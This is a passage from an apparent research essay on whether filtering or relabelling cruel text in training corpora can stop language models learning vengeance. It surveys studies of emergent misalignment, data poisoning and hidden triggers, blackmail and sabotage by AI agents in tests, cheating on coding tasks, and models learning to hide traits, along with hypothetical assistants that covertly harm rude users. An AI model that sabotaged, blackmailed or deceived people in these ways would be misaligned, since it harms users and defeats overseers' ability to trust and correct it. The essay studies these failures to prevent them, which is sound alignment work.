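| Clarity of the boundary | A machine appears, usually under a recognisable name | Often depends on why somebody acted |
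| What else is lost | Mainly knowledge about AI | Testimony, history, literature and the ability to recognise abuse |
| Whether a model could infer the motive anyway | Probably, if it treats machines like people | Almost certainly |

Made-up numbers can show how volume affects the result. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, 1 per cent of which depict cruelty, and a filter catches 99 per cent of these but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

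| | Depict cruelty | Do not depict cruelty |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 100 million | 9.9 billion |
| Removed | 99 million | 198 million |
| Left | 1 million | 9.702 billion |

The filter leaves a million cruel documents in place, and two-thirds of the documents it removes are not cruel. The figure of 1 per cent for cruel documents is reasonable, since the audit by Mendu and colleagues found that between 1.4 and 3.8 per cent of web pages promoted or discussed hatred or violence.

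The assumed accuracy, however, is very generous. Mendu and colleagues trained a small model called HarmFormer to filter web pages. It caught only 44 per cent of the pages that GPT-4 Omni had labelled as promoting hatred or violence, and 41 per cent of the pages it flagged did not have that label. A filter that missed as much as HarmFormer would leave 56 million cruel documents in the imaginary corpus. HarmFormer caught 88 per cent of sexual content, probably because pornography is easier to recognise from its vocabulary.

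Today's best models would make far fewer mistakes, but running them on the whole corpus is expensive. Developers usually save money by searching for suspicious words first and sending only the matching pages to a better classifier. This works for AI stories, because nearly all of them contain a word like "robot", but it would miss Tom's story, which contains no such word.

### Where cruelty begins

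Tice and colleagues could use a crude filter without losing much because little else in the corpus depends on AI. Their filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven tests of general ability, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model. A similar filter for human cruelty would look for "he" or "she" instead of "robot", together with the same verbs, "kills", "manipulates" and "deceives". It would remove most newspapers and almost every novel.

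A more careful filter would have to identify motives, and a story like Tom's may not make his motive clear. Texts about cruelty also range from victims' memoirs to attackers' manifestos, so the developer must decide whether to remove every depiction of cruelty or only those that approve of it. GPT-4 Omni and HarmFormer both often flagged pages that only reported hatred or violence.

Screening documents one at a time also does not guarantee a well-behaved model, because data that passes a safety check can still cause misalignment. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed this in October 2026, and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports it.

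### What else a filter removes

Experiments on toxic language give some idea of what a model might lose if cruelty were filtered out of its training text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered corpora. They measured toxicity with Perspective, an automatic tool that scores text for insults, threats and profanity. Their strictest toxicity filter removed 39 per cent of a web corpus. Heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. The model that recognised it best was trained on a corpus from which the least toxic documents had been removed.

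The strictest filter also made the models about 3 per cent worse on average at answering questions unrelated to toxicity, although this may be because it removed so much text. The mildest filter removed only 2 per cent of the corpus and had almost no effect on the answers. A developer can therefore filter out the worst material with little loss of performance, at least by this measure, but the loss grows as the filter becomes stricter.

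Books are especially hard to filter. In a second corpus, Longpre and colleagues found that books had the most profane and toxic content of any source, but were also among the best written. Leaving them out made the model's text less toxic but its answers to questions worse. Novels and memoirs also give some of the fullest accounts of why people are cruel, so a filter for cruel motives would probably remove much of this writing.

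Filtering can also disadvantage minorities. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to make OpenAI's early model GPT-2 less toxic. One method roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on inoffensive tweets in mainstream American English, but more than quadrupled it on inoffensive tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The model also got worse at continuing text in African-American English.

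Xu and colleagues blame the training examples. The people who labelled them often mistook African-American English for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so the classifiers learned to associate both with toxicity. None of the four methods filtered a pretraining corpus, but a filter that relied on similar classifiers would have the same fault. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) argues that a fair model must handle both text about different groups and text in their dialects. A filter for cruelty could easily mishandle text about different groups, because people who describe their own persecution have to say who was persecuted and what happened to them.

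A thorough filter for depictions of cruelty should remove Primo Levi's account of the guard who snatched away his icicle, along with most testimony from genocide survivors and most records of torture trials. The same filter could keep a Holocaust denial pamphlet, which may describe no violence at all because it was written to claim that none took place.

Developers might also use such filters deliberately. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could use alignment methods, points out that simple filters can remove specific historical events more easily than abstract ideas or viewpoints. Someone trying to remove ethnic hatred from a corpus might therefore find it easier to filter out the name of a massacre than the attitudes that led to it.

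A model needs some of this text to understand morality. Nobody strikes Levi in the icicle story, so a model that knew cruelty only as physical violence would not see the cruelty in it. Most depictions of cruelty also condemn it, openly or by implication, so deleting them removes the condemnation too. An assistant that had never read about abusive partners might not recognise one from a user's description, or might give advice that endangered the user.

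A model trained without text about AI would lose less than one trained without text about human cruelty. It would know little about AI systems and would be a poor adviser on AI policy, but a developer could restore much of that knowledge with a fairly small set of factual documents, which could not replace the twentieth century's testimony about cruelty.

### Lessons from 4chan

Filtering might even make bad behaviour harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. To this they added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, up to a quarter of the corpus. The table compares models trained with no 4chan posts to models trained with 10 per cent, after various attempts to make them less toxic. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower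 is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, as one would expect, but every treatment then left it less toxic than the model without them. Li and colleagues think this is because the posts gave the model a clearer representation of toxicity. A model has more features than it has dimensions to keep them in, so their directions overlap. If *v*ᵢ is a feature's direction, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

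*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over every other feature *j*

If a feature's entanglement is 0, steering can change it without changing other features, but if it is close to 1, steering will change some other feature almost as much. In a tiny model built to test the idea, adding more examples of a rare feature sharply reduced its entanglement. By analogy, a model trained on very little abusive text might represent abuse in almost the same way as slang, and then get worse at understanding slang when a developer tries to suppress the abuse.

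Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than it damaged the other model's. But even weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than the other model was under strong steering, and it did much less damage. The result therefore doesn't depend on the strongest setting.

"When Bad Data Leads to Good Models" is a weaker argument for keeping cruelty in a corpus than its title suggests. Its clean web text was C4, in which Mendu and colleagues still found some hateful pages, so the experiment compared a small amount of toxic text with larger amounts. The benefit from steering shrank once 4chan posts exceeded 10 per cent of the training data. The models were also very small, and their scores came from Perspective, which detects abusive language, so an assistant that politely told a rude user to take the wrong painkiller would still score well.

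Still, the result fits the odd finding in *Alignment Pretraining* that early exposure to badly behaved AIs was followed by better behaviour after post-training. Post-training a model against vengeance may likewise be easier if the model already has a clear concept of it.

### Why biology is easier to remove than malice

Filtering can work very well on the right subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2026) tried to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.4 per cent of the pretraining corpus. The filtered model did no better than chance on one version of a test of this knowledge, and it showed no apparent loss of ability in other fields. It remained largely ignorant even after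 they fine-tuned it on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed.

This filter was about as crude as the one for AI text, and it worked because of the kind of knowledge it removed. A laboratory procedure, such as growing a dangerous virus, depends on exact facts that appear in few documents and can't be worked out from general reading. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is much less effective against propensities such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge. They examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on a corpus filtered for harmful content, and found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered text.

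A model could learn about vengeance without any exact facts. It could learn from a sermon on forgiveness, which makes no sense unless people hold grudges, or from a law that forbids people to punish thieves themselves. Suppose a filter deletes Tom's account of the wedding morning but keeps a letter Ruth wrote him years later: "I never blamed you for leaving me on the doorstep. I'd have done the same if you had cost me my shop." Nothing in the letter is cruel, but it explains Tom's motive as well as his own account did.

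A model could also infer the idea of evil AI from other text. A model trained on no stories about rebellious computers would still have learned about slave revolts and resentful servants, and might predict that a machine with humanlike wants would behave similarly. A filter for AI stories fails to prevent this inference partly because it leaves stories about people in place. In this respect, filtering out evil AI differs less from filtering out human cruelty than it first appears.

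A model may not need much text to form a representation of malice. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a working vector for evil after the first 0.22 per cent of a model's pretraining. If cruel text is spread evenly through the corpus, the model had read about 0.22 per cent of it by that point. A filter that missed 1 per cent of the cruel text would leave more than four times that amount. The comparison is rough, because the remaining cruel text would be spread much more thinly through a filtered corpus.

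Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a prompt can supply what was removed from the training text. When O'Brien and colleagues put the biology they had filtered out into a prompt, their models could use it to answer questions. A user could just as easily supply an example of cruelty by pasting in a story about revenge and asking for the next chapter.

Filtering can still be useful, because a model can know about vengeance without being inclined to seek it. A developer who removes cruel text should aim to change how the Assistant responds to insults, so it may not matter that the model can explain *The Count of Monte Cristo*.

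### Whether the number or the proportion matters

In the imaginary corpus, the filter leaves a million cruel documents, but only about one document in 9,700 is cruel. Whether the filter has succeeded depends on whether the number of cruel documents or their proportion determines the Assistant's behaviour.

The effect of data poisoning seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents, not their proportion of the training data. But insults are far more common in training text than an attacker's trigger, and people respond to them in many ways. Whether a model learns to retaliate therefore probably depends on what proportion of characters who resemble the Assistant take revenge when insulted.

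A filter can reduce the number of revenge stories but raise the proportion of insult stories that end in revenge. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 stories in which someone insults a capable adviser. The adviser takes revenge in 10,000 of them and lets it go in the rest. The table compares an accurate filter with a clumsy one, again with invented numbers. The clumsy filter removes only the most violent 30 per cent of the revenge stories, but it also removes half of the others because they contain the insult.

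| | Revenge | Forgiveness | Share that take revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| Accurate filter | 100 | 88,200 | 0.1% |
| Clumsy filter | 7,000 | 45,000 | 13% |

The clumsy filter removes 3,000 revenge stories, yet a model trained on the remaining text would have more reason to expect revenge. It would also learn a particularly unhelpful kind, because the remaining revenge stories are the ones with polite avengers. A filter based on offensive words would tend to make this mistake.

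A developer can largely avoid this problem with AI stories by removing every page that mentions AI, whether favorably or not. The model then has very little text suggesting that AI is either good or evil. The same approach wouldn't work for human cruelty, because nobody could remove every page on which one person offends another.

### The case for an incomplete filter

The fourth premise is right that developers can't remove cruel motives completely, but that doesn't mean they shouldn't try to remove any. If the strength of a trait depends on how much text supports it, removing most of that text should weaken the trait, and several experiments suggest that it does.

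The filter for AI text was clumsy and incomplete, but the model still chose fewer misaligned actions. In *Story Imprinting*, cutting the sabotage stories from 2,000 to 100, as a filter that caught 95 per cent of them would, nearly eliminated GPT-4.1's harmful advice in the stricter test.

A filter may not have to catch most of the harmful text if it catches the most influential examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each harmful example in a fine-tuning dataset contributed to emergent misalignment. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model made the misalignment substantially weaker. A simple rating of how harmful each example was could also identify influential ones. The estimates worked best on the model that had produced them, so a developer might have to repeat the work for each new model.

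*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a tool that predicts how a dataset will misalign a model and uses the predictions to clean the data. The researchers tried it on UltraChat, a real collection of conversations used in post-training. All four models they fine-tuned showed less misalignment on a multiple-choice test when trained on the cleaned data than when trained on the original data or a random half of it. For one of the four, an ordinary classifier did equally well.

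All of these results except the one for AI text come from fine-tuning, where a developer may have only a few thousand examples to check. The same methods could be much less effective on billions of documents, where many weak influences might replace each strong one the developer removes. But midtraining uses far less text than pretraining, and Tice and colleagues found that bad examples added at that stage did more lasting damage. A developer could have a capable model read all of the midtraining text and filter the rest of the corpus lightly or not at all.

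The affinity effect suggests that a story in which a patient, knowledgeable adviser quietly ruins a rude client may do more harm than a biography of Himmler, because the Assistant is much more like the adviser. Such stories are probably rare and few have much historical value, so a filter aimed at them could leave nearly all testimony and scholarship in place. It would need to classify stories by plot rather than vocabulary, which a small classifier from 2025 could not do but a good language model now can. It would also have to keep stories in which the adviser lets the insult go. Developers who wanted to keep the revenge stories too could rewrite or label them. Minder and colleagues list some methods that do this with harmful text.

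This would still take more work than searching for "HAL 9000", and famous avengers such as Captain Nemo would survive in summaries, reviews and school essays. Researchers could test whether this filtering makes an assistant less vengeful by using the method they have already used for text about AI. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training each of their models from start to finish at about $35,000. Comparing two such models, one trained with the vengeful advisers and one without, would provide the first direct evidence on whether filtering human cruelty works.

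## Changing what models learn from cruel text without removing it

A developer who filters revenge stories out of a corpus also removes much of what a model could learn from them about revenge. The developer can instead keep the stories and influence what the model learns from them. On this view, it is fine for a model to understand cruelty thoroughly, as long as the Assistant isn't cruel.

Whatever a model knows about cruelty can reappear in its output when a user or an unusual situation calls for it. Filtering doesn't remove this risk either, because a prompt can supply what the corpus lacks. It is therefore useful to compare methods by how firmly each separates the Assistant from the cruel characters the model knows about.

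Researchers have tried at least six methods, but they don't seem to have tested any of them on sadism, spite or vengeance specifically. The table shows what they measured instead.

| Method | Stage | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling harmful text | Pretraining | Offensive language |
| Rewriting harmful text | Pretraining | Willingness to help with harmful requests |
| Adding stories of good conduct | Between pretraining and post-training | Blackmail, sabotage and other misconduct by AI agents |
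| Asking for the bad trait during training | Fine-tuning | Emergent misalignment |
| Adding a few good examples | After harmful fine-tuning | Emergent misalignment |
| Strengthening helpful features | While the model is running | Emergent misalignment |

### Labels for harmful text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, left offensive text in the corpus but told the model which parts were offensive. They split 1.95 million documents into sentences and scored each sentence with an automatic toxicity detector. Then they put a "bad" marker in front of the sentences that scored above a threshold and a "good" marker in front of the others. A model trained on this text learns two distributions,

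*P*(text | good) and *P*(text | bad),

where an ordinary model learns only a mixture of them. To get inoffensive writing, the researchers started the model off with the good marker.

The model pretrained with the markers produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for a model trained normally. Pretraining a model normally and adding the markers afterwards worked much less well, even with 1.6 billion tokens of labelled text. These models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters, but the idea of labelling text early has lasted.

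How well this method works on cruelty depends on how accurately the text is labeled. Tom's "Sorry, mine's at the garage" is polite, so a toxicity detector would mark it as good, and a developer who asked the model for good text would be asking for more text like it. A capable language model could instead label whole stories by motive and mark Tom's story as vengeful. This would take far more compute than running a small detector, and nobody seems to have tried it.

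### Rewriting the lynching postcard

Maini and colleagues combined labels with several other changes to the corpus. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then had a language model rewrite pages with middling scores so that they explained the harm. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses. They then rewrote those conversations as moral lessons in the style of educational web pages. They also scattered a warning marker through unsafe passages. When the trained model writes, it can compare several possible continuations and discard the half most likely to lead to the marker.

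The researchers tested models with 1.7 billion parameters after safety training and then some fine-tuning on school maths problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests as they added each change.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
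| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With warning markers as well | About 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly worse, which fits the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues. The markers also had to be added early. When Maini and colleagues added them only in post-training, about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded.

Whether a model refuses to explain how to hack a bank doesn't necessarily show whether it is kind or cruel, though. A model could score perfectly on this test and still give bad medical advice to someone who had insulted it, since that person's request would be harmless.

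Rewriting can also change what a model learns about motives from a text. One of the pages was the caption of a postcard of the Duluth lynchings. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent blames racism and "a lack of understanding". The best evidence on the original page that people enjoyed the killings is that such postcards were popular souvenirs, but the opening of the conversation doesn't mention this. It also describes the victims as hanging from trees, although the mob used a lamp post.

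Unlike the original, the new version condemns the lynchings, and a child could read it. But a corpus rewritten entirely this way would describe few people who hurt others because they wanted to. Wu and Shi found that language models tend to underreport malice, and this tendency would make the problem worse. A model trained on such a corpus might be nicer but also easier for a malicious person to fool. A developer could avoid some of this by keeping the original and adding the explanation after it.

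### Stories about good characters

Developers can also leave the cruel text in place and add better examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents written by language models before its post-training. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and others were openly fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail in Anthropic's test from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

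In about 12,000 of the stories, the AI shows what the researchers call good "mental health" by setting healthy boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The narrator describes what is going on in its mind. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They are the closest thing in this research to training against vengeance, because a character who can stay calm when insulted has less reason to retaliate. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure that the psychological content matters, since any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well. The tests they report also don't include a user who insults the model.

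They also found that training examples work better when they explain the reasons for good behaviour. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations much like those in the tests, and its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. If this holds for vengeance, a story in which an adviser doesn't retaliate for an insult will do less good than one that also explains why. She might think that the client is frightened, or that his rudeness doesn't make a wrong dose of insulin any less dangerous.

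OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. All the documents came from the collection that Tice and colleagues had made. The researchers then trained all three versions to reason well, mostly on maths and code, with no safety training.

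On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In seven conversational tests, the two versions trained on the documents mostly behaved alike, and neither did worse than the version trained without them. On one test, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

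The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail was the one conversational test on which OpenAI's good documents produced clearly better results than its bad ones, and Anthropic's documents also reduced blackmail. OpenAI's documents mostly described an AI facing a particular choice, whereas Anthropic's gave a fuller picture of one character and its reasons. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which reinforced what the documents had taught, while OpenAI's further training was unrelated to good conduct.

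Training a model on a few hundred thousand documents about forgiving advisers might change its answers to questions about forgiveness without changing what it does when another agent cheats it. Any test should therefore include tasks where the model acts as an agent, and should come after all of the model's training.

### People or machines as good examples

Both companies used documents about AIs, which makes sense if a developer fears that a model has learned how to behave from fictional AIs such as HAL. It is less clear that the good examples should be AIs if the model learns cruelty from human characters.

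One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that teaching a model to advise people well can also improve its own conduct. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations did as much to prevent misconduct by the AI as training on 85 million tokens of examples in which an AI was itself tempted to misbehave. A developer could easily write such conversations about revenge. A user might ask about flooding the bathroom to get back at a landlord, and the assistant could take the grievance seriously while explaining why that is a bad idea.

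Making the hero an AI isn't enough by itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues added 5,219 public-domain stories to a model's training data, each rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories improved the model's answers much less than documents that described an AI's choices directly. The comparison favors the direct documents, because they closely matched the test questions, while much of a novel is about scenery and other characters.

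A model's conduct can also depend on the name it is given. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage a rival's cancer research when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. If a model associates good conduct with one name, it may therefore behave worse when a company has it play "Max from customer service". Stories about many kinds of helper, human and artificial, seem safer than stories about Claude alone.

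The affinity effect suggests choosing helpers who resemble the Assistant in manner and role, whether they are human or AI. Nelson Mandela, who invited a former jailer to his inauguration as president, is a great example of forgiveness, but a pharmacist who is patient with a rude customer is closer to the Assistant's daily work. Researchers could easily test whether it matters if the helper is human or AI by writing each story twice, once with a human pharmacist and once with an AI pharmacist, and comparing how assistants trained on each set respond to insults.

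### Asking for the bad trait

Sometimes a developer needs a dataset that teaches something useful along with something bad. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that they could separate the two by training with an instruction that asks for the bad trait, then removing the instruction afterward.

In their simplest example, they wanted to teach GPT-4.1 to write in capitals, but all their training answers were also in Spanish. They put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example. When they left that instruction out after training, the model answered in English, and still often in capitals.

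They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, one contained answers that cheated at a task, and the third contained only expressions of strange tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment on all three, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples.

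Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising. If a model gives the next word a probability *p*, training pushes that word's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the model gives a poisonous answer from a helpful assistant a probability of 2 per cent, the push is proportional to 0.98, and some of it may go towards making the assistant malicious in general. If the instruction raises that probability to 70 per cent, the push is proportional to only 0.3, which puts less pressure on the assistant's general character to change. Korbak's "bad" marker may work in a similar way, by linking offensive text to the marker instead of to the model's normal way of writing.

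An instruction has to accurately describe the behaviour being trained, though. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to misbehave only when a secret trigger appeared in the user's message. Telling it during training that it was malicious and evil did little to prevent this, but telling it that it was malicious only when the message contained an unusual token worked well, even though the instruction didn't name the token.

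Vengeance has the same form, with an insult as the trigger. So the prompt "You sabotage users who insult you" might do much more to stop a model from picking up revenge than "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which might do little. The sabotage stories in *Story Imprinting* would be a good test. Each story followed a request for one, but the trait still passed to the Assistant, so presenting the text as fiction was not enough to prevent it.

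Inoculation also doesn't fully remove the trait. Tan and colleagues found that their models still gave malicious answers in rare cases, and that some ordinary-looking instructions about writing code could make the malicious behavior return. They tested inoculation only in fine-tuning on examples. To inoculate a model during pretraining, a developer would need a suitable description for every cruel document in the corpus.

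### Repairing a model afterwards

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o malicious by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then restored it by fine-tuning it on about 120 good answers. The answers didn't have to be about code. The researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to fix.

A small set of helpful answers to polite questions probably wouldn't remove a conditional grudge. The assistants that learned revenge from stories were already helpful to polite users, so training on another 120 such answers would have had almost nothing to correct. The examples would need to include insults, and a developer who didn't know about the grudge might not think to add them.

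OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes a repair that requires no retraining. Wang and colleagues had looked for features that became more active in malicious copies of GPT-4o, and this follow-up looked for features that became less active. Many of these related to answering questions or giving advice, and one responded to sad news and remorse. The feature that weakened most, which the researchers call the "assistant persona" feature, is usually most active at the marker that opens an assistant's message. When they strengthened it, under 1 per cent of the malicious models' answers were misaligned and under 1 per cent were incoherent.

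Weakening the helpful features in a healthy model often did little to make it malicious. OpenAI therefore treats them as protection against malice, whereas the toxic persona feature drives it. Strengthening the assistant persona makes answers clear and practical but less creative.

It also might not work against revenge. An assistant that recommends the wrong painkiller to a rude user is still calm, practical and full of advice, so its assistant persona feature may be fully active while it does the harm. Researchers could test this by insulting an assistant trained on sabotage stories and then measuring that feature.

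### Whether post-training outweighs the corpus

This work on the corpus would be unnecessary if post-training decided the Assistant's character anyway. That argument came up in response to *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), an essay about how developers asked models to play an AI assistant without saying much about who the assistant was. Models then had to work out the rest, partly from what people had written about AI.

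Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that writing about misaligned AI does much to cause it. He imagined a model with two possible characters, one good and one bad. More discussion of bad AI might shift the odds between them by "a couple bits", where each bit doubles the odds. He argued that post-training applies so much more pressure that it outweighs this effect. Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, also expected post-training to provide most of the assurance. Hubinger was discussing stories about AI, but his argument applies equally to stories about people.

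Its weakness is that post-training can only choose between characters when they would behave differently. In Hubinger's model, each training example changes the odds by

log₂ [*P*(answer | good character) / *P*(answer | bad character)]

bits. Suppose the bad character is a vengeful adviser who is always helpful to polite people but sabotages half of those who insult him, and suppose that revenge stories in the corpus have made him four times as likely as a forgiving adviser, a shift of two bits. A good answer to a polite user is equally likely from either of them, so it is worth log₂ 1, or nothing. A good answer to a rude user is worth log₂ (1/0.5), or one bit.

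| Post-training examples | Shift towards forgiveness | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 with polite users | 0 bits | 4 to 1 for the vengeful adviser |
| 12 with rude users | 12 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the forgiving adviser |

Real training is less tidy than this example. Vivek Hebbar, replying to Hubinger, expected it to differ so much from this kind of calculation that Hubinger's argument would at best halve the worry. But the example still shows why the total amount of post-training is a poor guide. Hubinger is probably right about insults in ordinary chat, because developers have plenty of rude conversations to train on, but he is less likely to be right about situations nobody thought to include, such as an agent finding that another company's agent has been cheating it for weeks.

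Something similar seems to have happened with blackmail. Kutasov, Hubinger, Marks and colleagues think that Claude 4's safety training left a gap. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model didn't use tools, so they think that when the model was managing a company's email, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect. They report in their public summary that a smaller version of the safety training, run on a smaller model, reduced the misconduct only slightly, and that the improvement soon stopped.

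Post-training can also teach a model to hide a trait. In another reply to the essay, the pseudonymous writer janus imagined a developer punishing a model for any mention of Sydney, the hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023. The model might learn to pretend it had never heard of Sydney while still being influenced by it. Janus would rather teach the model to acknowledge what Sydney did and to be different. The same reasoning favours keeping cruel text in the corpus.

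### What harmless fine-tuning undoes

If post-training only covers up what a model learned from its corpus, further training might uncover it. Two studies seem to show this. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a Llama 3.1 model trained until it refused every harmful request in a standard test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples of following instructions, 67 per cent of the harmful requests succeeded. Using 5,000 examples raised this by only one more percentage point. Maini and colleagues found that fine-tuning on maths problems nearly quadrupled the success rate of harmful requests against a normally pretrained model, but made little difference to the model they had pretrained for safety.

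These experiments show that refusals are fragile, but not that malice returns. A model that has just been trained to follow instructions may follow harmful ones too, out of obedience rather than ill will. To show that vengeance returns, researchers would have to find an assistant that harmed rude users before post-training, stopped afterwards, and started again after further training on maths.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes a more general tendency called elasticity. Models were easier to train back towards an earlier state than forward to a new one. But they returned quickly to their pretrained behaviour after fine-tuning that opposed their post-training, such as training on unsafe examples after safe ones, so this is not evidence that harmless examples have the same effect.

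Wang and colleagues found that after 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless text written by people, GPT-4o began to give slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned answers. A version of GPT-4o trained only to be helpful, which OpenAI uses for internal tests, sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject, and training on harmless human text made this worse. The training may have brought back human characters the model had learned from the corpus, or the unfamiliar prose may just have damaged the model.

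Good tendencies from early training can last too. Tice and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents about well-behaved AIs survived harmless fine-tuning, and in Anthropic's experiments the effect of the constitution and the stories survived reinforcement learning. If what a model learns early is hard to remove later, developers have reason to add forgiving characters to the corpus as well as to worry about the vengeful ones.

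### Punishing without wanting revenge

Training an assistant never to retaliate could make it easy to exploit. An agent that negotiates for a small business must be able to walk away from a cheat, and one that handles refunds must refuse people who have lied to it before. The aim is to train an agent that does these things when they are useful but has no wish to see anyone suffer.

How much punishment is useful depends on the situation. In the repeated game that Akata and colleagues used, a player who betrays a cooperator earns 10 points that round instead of 8. If the victim defects in the next round, the cheat earns at most 5 instead of 8, so one round of punishment is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the victim notices only half of all betrayals, it needs two rounds. A vengeful player might keep punishing until the end of the game, but both players lose 3 points in each round beyond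 what deterrence requires.

Deterrence is harder in the last round of a repeated game, because punishment can no longer affect the future. An agent that punishes only to deter won't punish then, and a rival who knows this can cheat it safely. A vengeful agent would still punish, which is one reason training might favour revenge. But an agent that follows a rule would punish too. A library fines people for late books even when they are about to move abroad, and it does so whether or not any librarian wants borrowers to suffer. A developer could train an agent to announce such a rule in advance and keep to it.

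Good training examples would therefore include people and AIs who stand up for themselves. An adviser might warn a client that she will end the meeting if he keeps shouting, and when he does, give him the correct dose and then end it. A trader might stop dealing with a cheat until he repays what he took. In both cases the other person knows the penalty and how to avoid it, whereas the victim of the secret sabotage in *Story Imprinting* couldn't learn anything from it. If the training text contained only characters who put up with everything, a model might learn that the choice is between submission and revenge.

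To tell the two kinds of agent apart, a developer could let the agent either block a cheat from all future trades or block him and also wipe out his savings. The cheat would never find out who did it. Wiping out his savings adds no protection and deters nobody, so an agent that acts only to protect itself has no reason to do it. The developer should give more weight to this choice than to the agent's explanation, because people who take revenge often say they did it as a deterrent, and the model was trained on many such excuses.
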